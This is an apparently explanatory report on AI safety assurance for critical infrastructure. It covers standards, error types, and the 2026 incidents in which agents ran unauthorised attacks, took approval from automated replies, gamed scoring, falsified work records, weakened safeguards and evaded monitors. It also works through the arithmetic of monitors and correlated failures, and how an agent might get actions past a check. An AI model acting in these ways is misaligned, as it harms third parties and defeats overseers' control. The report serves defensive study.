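IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, equipment that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing of software at this level, but its guidance describes ultra-high reliability as difficult to demonstrate that way. Engineers therefore rely heavily on lists of recommended practices, which become stricter at each higher level. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that specialists still did not agree on what following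 these practices proves about a system's reliability.

The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at the upper three levels. A later technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), gives guidance on AI in safety functions more broadly, including the use of conventional equipment to keep an AI-controlled machine safe, but adds no requirements. The car industry has gone further. Salako and Muhammad list ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software; ISO 21448, which covers functions that prove inadequate without any fault; ISO/PAS 8800, which gives guidance that adapts both to AI; and UL 4600, which provides a structure for examining the evidence that a driverless vehicle is safe.

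Aviation regulators set the billion-hour target for airliner systems but left software faults out of the calculation. The committee that wrote the software rules concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of such faults with enough confidence, so manufacturers must follow prescribed development and testing practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this meant setting a target and then accepting insufficient evidence that it had been met. The airlines' safety record is a good answer to that criticism, but it comes from software with requirements that engineers could write down and check. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service, which would be much harder to certify by the same means.

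Nuclear regulators have been more willing to limit how reliable anyone may claim software to be. Under draft British guidance from 1991, a safety analysis could never assume that software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A designer who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. The protection system for the Sizewell B reactor needed to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the one proposed for a later British reactor no more than once in a billion. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators jointly published considerations for AI in nuclear plants, but these are advice rather than new rules.

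In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies advise but don't require operators to ask whether a job needs AI, test the AI before relying on it, keep human oversight, and make sure it can fail safely. Al-Refai and colleagues want graded certification for AI agents, like aviation's, with more evidence required for more dangerous uses, but they found no standard way to evaluate whether an agent is trustworthy.

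The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, though the Act sets no maximum failure rate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the infrastructure uses and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

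## Whether a more capable machine is a safer one, and whether machines can check each other

Developers will probably have replaced today's best models several times by the time the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. An operator who doesn't trust today's models may hope that a later one will be safe enough. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the kind of mistake the operator is worried about.

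### Errors of competence and errors of aim

A machine makes an error of competence when it can't do the task, for example when it misdiagnoses a fault or forecasts the wrong voltage. These errors should become rarer as machines improve. A machine makes an error of aim when it competently does something nobody wanted. If it also acts on something it had no authority to touch, it makes an error of scope.

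Errors of aim existed before AI agents. The Mars Polar Lander's software made one when it followed its specification and shut down the engines too early. In a fixed-rule machine, such errors come from the specification. An agent can also learn them in training, for example if its developers reward finished tasks without checking how the agent finished them. Greater skill doesn't correct an error of aim and can increase the damage, as it did at PocketOS.

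Suppose an agent handles 10,000 faults a year, and an error of scope does 20 times as much damage as an error of competence. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of competence | 100 | 10 |
| Errors of scope | 5 | 10 |
| All errors | 105 | 20 |
| Damage, in units of one error of competence | 200 | 210 |

The newer agent makes a fifth as many mistakes but does slightly more damage. If it made three scope errors instead of ten, it would do only 70 units of damage.

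More capable models may pursue the wrong goal less often, because many of these errors start as misunderstandings and a more capable model should be better at working out what its owner meant. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

### Attacks nobody asked for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before the model's release in September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

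AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI had also given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted route already seemed closed when the test began. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI changed the instructions to restrict the task to a list of local systems. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

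These percentages reflect both willingness and skill, because AISI counted completed attacks. If two models each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and one succeeded in 73% of its attempts and the other in 16%, their results would roughly match those of Astra and Sol, even though both were equally willing to attack. Skill has certainly risen. In December, AISI reported on a harder test, taking control of a well-defended simulated company network. Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

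AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often overall than the older models, so the gap may not be due only to Astra finishing more of the attacks it starts. The harm to someone whose software the model has tampered with is the same either way.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and this suggests better judgement. The reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

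### The July attack and other incidents

One of the incidents behind Hochstein's prediction happened in July 2026, when agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated during the test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

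The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark. They tried to get a passing score anyway, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Other agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They were competent enough to divide the work and reach milestones that none could have reached alone. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a separate study, where teams of agents produced more effective solutions than single agents but kept less closely to what people wanted.

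Other incidents are harder to classify. In four of them, Claude models acted on the real internet during hacking tests, although the instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic reports that an outside partner built the tests and that a misconfiguration left the models connected. In Leveson's terms, Claude's process model was wrong, and even a machine with faultless aims might have attacked the same targets.

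AISI had an incident of its own when it ran seven models 122 times in total on two simulated networks. Sol twice acted outside the network it had permission to attack. OpenAI reports that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do with their internet access, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of this behaviour, but Astra's later results suggest they would not have prevented all of it.

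OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is evidence for both sides, because a more capable model had a serious error of aim, but its developer found the error and held the model back. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on general release about two weeks before AISI published its December results, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those results measure how well the model can attack a network, not how reliably it stays within its scope.

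### Evidence that aims can improve

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, claims that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in a simulation and counted cases of serious misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra (about one in 1,600 tasks) and 73 for Sol (about one in 740). Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra's 34 cases included using access that nobody had granted and weakening a safeguard on a live system. Astra also searched for login details more often than Sol did.

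OpenAI and AISI could both be right. An agent can finish most coding tasks without breaking a rule, but AISI's test began after the permitted route had failed. Suppose an older agent exceeds its scope in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks and in 5% of tasks where the permitted route is blocked. A newer agent does so in 1 of every 2,000 ordinary tasks and in 25% of blocked ones. If 10 tasks in 10,000 are blocked, the older agent exceeds its scope about 10 times and the newer one about 7 times. If 100 are blocked, the older agent does so about 15 times and the newer one about 30 times. An operator would therefore need to know how often its agents are blocked to judge which one would exceed its scope less often.

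OpenAI revised its report six days after the release to stress that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra is very good at noticing when it is being tested, so it might behave well to pass. A model may also do well on tests that resemble past incidents because its developers have trained away the behaviour seen in those incidents. AISI calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

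The best evidence that capability can improve a machine's aims comes from using one model to correct another. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small language models. These included deception, seeking power, and exploiting a flaw in a goal instead of doing what the user wanted. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to two days. They proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, checked the score and tried again.

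The agents reduced all ten. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while the human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The training also made all ten models somewhat worse at following precise instructions, and the researchers' check let through losses of up to 12 percentage points.

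Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training examples for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. So a supervisor may not have to be as capable as the machine it corrects. But the method needs a score that it can try to improve, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no benchmark for new or rare kinds of misbehaviour. Like most of the tools for power grids, it works best on failures that somebody has already described.

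### How far these tests apply to infrastructure

None of these figures estimates how often an agent on a power grid would exceed its authority. AISI and OpenAI were studying hacking, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. A grid agent would have a different task and should have far fewer tools. SMART only produces forecasts, so it can't exceed its authority in this way.

The situation in which the agents went wrong could easily arise on a grid, though. Suppose an agent has orders to keep the voltage on a line below 105% of its nominal value, and its solar farms have already cut their output as far as they can. If it can control batteries in a neighbouring district, it might use them. The voltage would fall, but the neighbouring operators would lose a reserve without knowing it. The agent at PocketOS was in a similar position when its login details didn't match.

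An operator could test for this before giving an agent any control. In a simulated control room, engineers would give the agent problems it can't solve with its permitted actions, make unpermitted actions available too, and count how often it stops and asks. They should vary the wording of the limits, since AISI's results suggest that wording matters but is not enough. A person also has to be there to answer, because an automatic reply could make matters worse.

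Agents are also getting better at hacking, so software barriers that would stop a weaker agent may not stop a stronger one. A protective layer is therefore safer if the agent can't reach it, like an old-fashioned relay with no network connection. In response to AISI's December results, British cybersecurity officials advised organisations to disconnect any system that doesn't need to be online, TRT Haber reports. Utilities that follow this advice will also have fewer places to install an AI agent.

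### One machine watching another

If people can't supervise agents closely enough, another machine might be able to. It can read every command, and its job is sometimes easier than the agent's. For example, confirming that a backup exists before a deletion takes less skill than repairing the service.

AI companies already depend on machines to check other machines. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with software tools and, inside the company, alerts people who can stop it. Anthropic knew of four incidents and had Claude review 9.2 million records of past runs to look for more like them. Claude found the same four and no others as serious. No human team could have read so much. But if a model wrongly flagged just one record in 1,000, people would have 9,200 false alarms to check. METR also had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable".

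Chen and colleagues used Claude to monitor other copies of Claude. One copy read each method's code before training, and another compared the code with the written description. A further check after each run found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same training to try to get a better score by chance. The researchers reported none of the 39 as a winning method. The check seems to have been useful, but if the agents and their monitors both misclassified some kinds of cheating as acceptable, the 39 would not include those cases.

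An agent with the wrong aim is harder to watch, because it may treat the watcher as an obstacle. The agents in the July attack wrongly assumed that the scoring program would read the records of their work, so they worked hard to find ways to alter them. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. A watcher on a power grid should therefore take its readings directly from the equipment rather than from the agent's own log.

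OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, and that it could sometimes avoid detection by the company's monitors. Those results came largely from tests in which researchers had told it to try. Still, they mean that a monitor that works against accidental mistakes may not work against an agent that is looking for gaps. Even if the agent tries at random, 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden action past a monitor that misses 1% of them.

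### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous action in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same action once in a million (1,000 × 1,000). Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that affects both. Out of ten million dangerous actions, each check misses 10,000, and both miss the 1,000 that have the shared cause. The other 9,000 failures of each check coincide only about eight times by chance. The pair therefore misses about 1,008 actions, or about one in 10,000, which is about 100 times as many as if their failures were independent.

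The table repeats the calculation for other shares, and for three checks if the shared cause affects all of them.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1 million cases | Once in 1 billion |
| 2% | Once in 48,000 | Once in 50,000 |
| 10% | Once in 10,000 | Once in 10,000 |
| 50% | Once in 2,000 | Once in 2,000 |

Once the checks share even a few of their failures, a third check of the same kind adds almost nothing. Better checks may not help much either. Suppose developers make each check five times as reliable, but only by removing failures that the two didn't share. Each now misses 2,000 of the ten million dangerous actions instead of 10,000. The 1,000 shared failures remain, so the pair still misses about one in 10,000, and customers are no safer even though the company could truthfully report that both of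 its models had become five times as reliable.

### Twenty-seven programs and 350 language models

John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured how often independently written programs fail together in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.

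Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two cases. Some programmers had made the same mistake in a difficult piece of geometry. In other cases, different mistakes happened to cause failures on the same awkward inputs.

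Diversity still helped a great deal. By Knight and Leveson's counts, an average pair of versions failed together on about 13 cases in a million, so a pair was more than 50 times as reliable as one version by this measure. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one in a million cases. About 2% of an average version's failures coincided with those of any given other version, which corresponds to the second row of the table. Supporters of the method objected that students are not professional engineers, and a more careful process might well have removed some of the shared mistakes, though it would not have made difficult inputs easier.

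Language models may have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they differed in both.

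Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that a language model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to its own. A machine with that bias, if used to monitor other agents, would be most lenient towards those whose mistakes it was least able to detect.

Both studies used models that are now old, and mostly tested how they answered questions, not how they controlled equipment. Xia's simulated grid provides more direct evidence from 2026. In it, a check that relied on the same falsified data as the agent missed nearly all the unsafe requests. The incidents of 2026 add a little evidence that choosing a watcher from a rival company doesn't guarantee different behaviour, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real systems during tests.

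### Diverse checks and how to test them

Supporters of machine oversight can reply that these results are a reason to choose different kinds of check rather than give up on checking. In Xia's experiment, readings from separate meters cut the share of unsafe requests that got through from 95% to 3.1%. On a grid, one check might be a language model that reads the agent's plan, another a fixed-rule program that calculates the resulting voltages, and a third a relay that measures the line. They could still fail together, for example if the line's official limit was wrong, but they have far less in common than three language models do. Chen and colleagues similarly combined AI monitors with operating-system restrictions that kept the final test data out of the agents' reach.

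An older and less capable model might also make a good watcher. It would probably have fewer ways to exceed its scope, and the Sonnet 5 result suggests it could still detect a good deal of bad behaviour in a stronger model. But it may not understand a plan that the stronger model has worked out over many hours. The owner can reduce this problem by making the agent submit small steps that the older model can follow, though this would slow the agent down.

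An operator can measure whether two checks are different enough. Engineers would run 100,000 dangerous actions through the first check in a simulation, then give the ones it misses, say 100, to the second. If the two are independent and equally good, the second should catch all or nearly all of them. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the second will miss about ten. To show directly that the pair misses no more than one dangerous action in 100,000, the engineers would need about 300,000 cases without a joint miss, by the same rule of three that applies to failure-free testing.

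The choice of cases matters as much as the number. Outsiders should write most of them, as in a fair test of unfamiliar failures. Some should come from an agent that is trying to get past the checks, because an agent with the wrong aim would not choose its actions at random. Engineers also need to cut off anything both checks depend on, such as a power supply, a network or a clock, and see whether either check still works. They should repeat the test after every update and avoid updating both checks on the same night.

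An operator could do most of this in a few weeks for an AI voltage controller with a relay behind it. It is much harder for an agent that repairs cloud services, because engineers often can't agree on which actions are dangerous, and without that agreement they can't tell whether both checks missed one. The hardest cases to include are interactions nobody has thought of. An operator can look for those only while the system is running, by recording every dangerous action that gets past one check and finding out whether the other would have stopped it.
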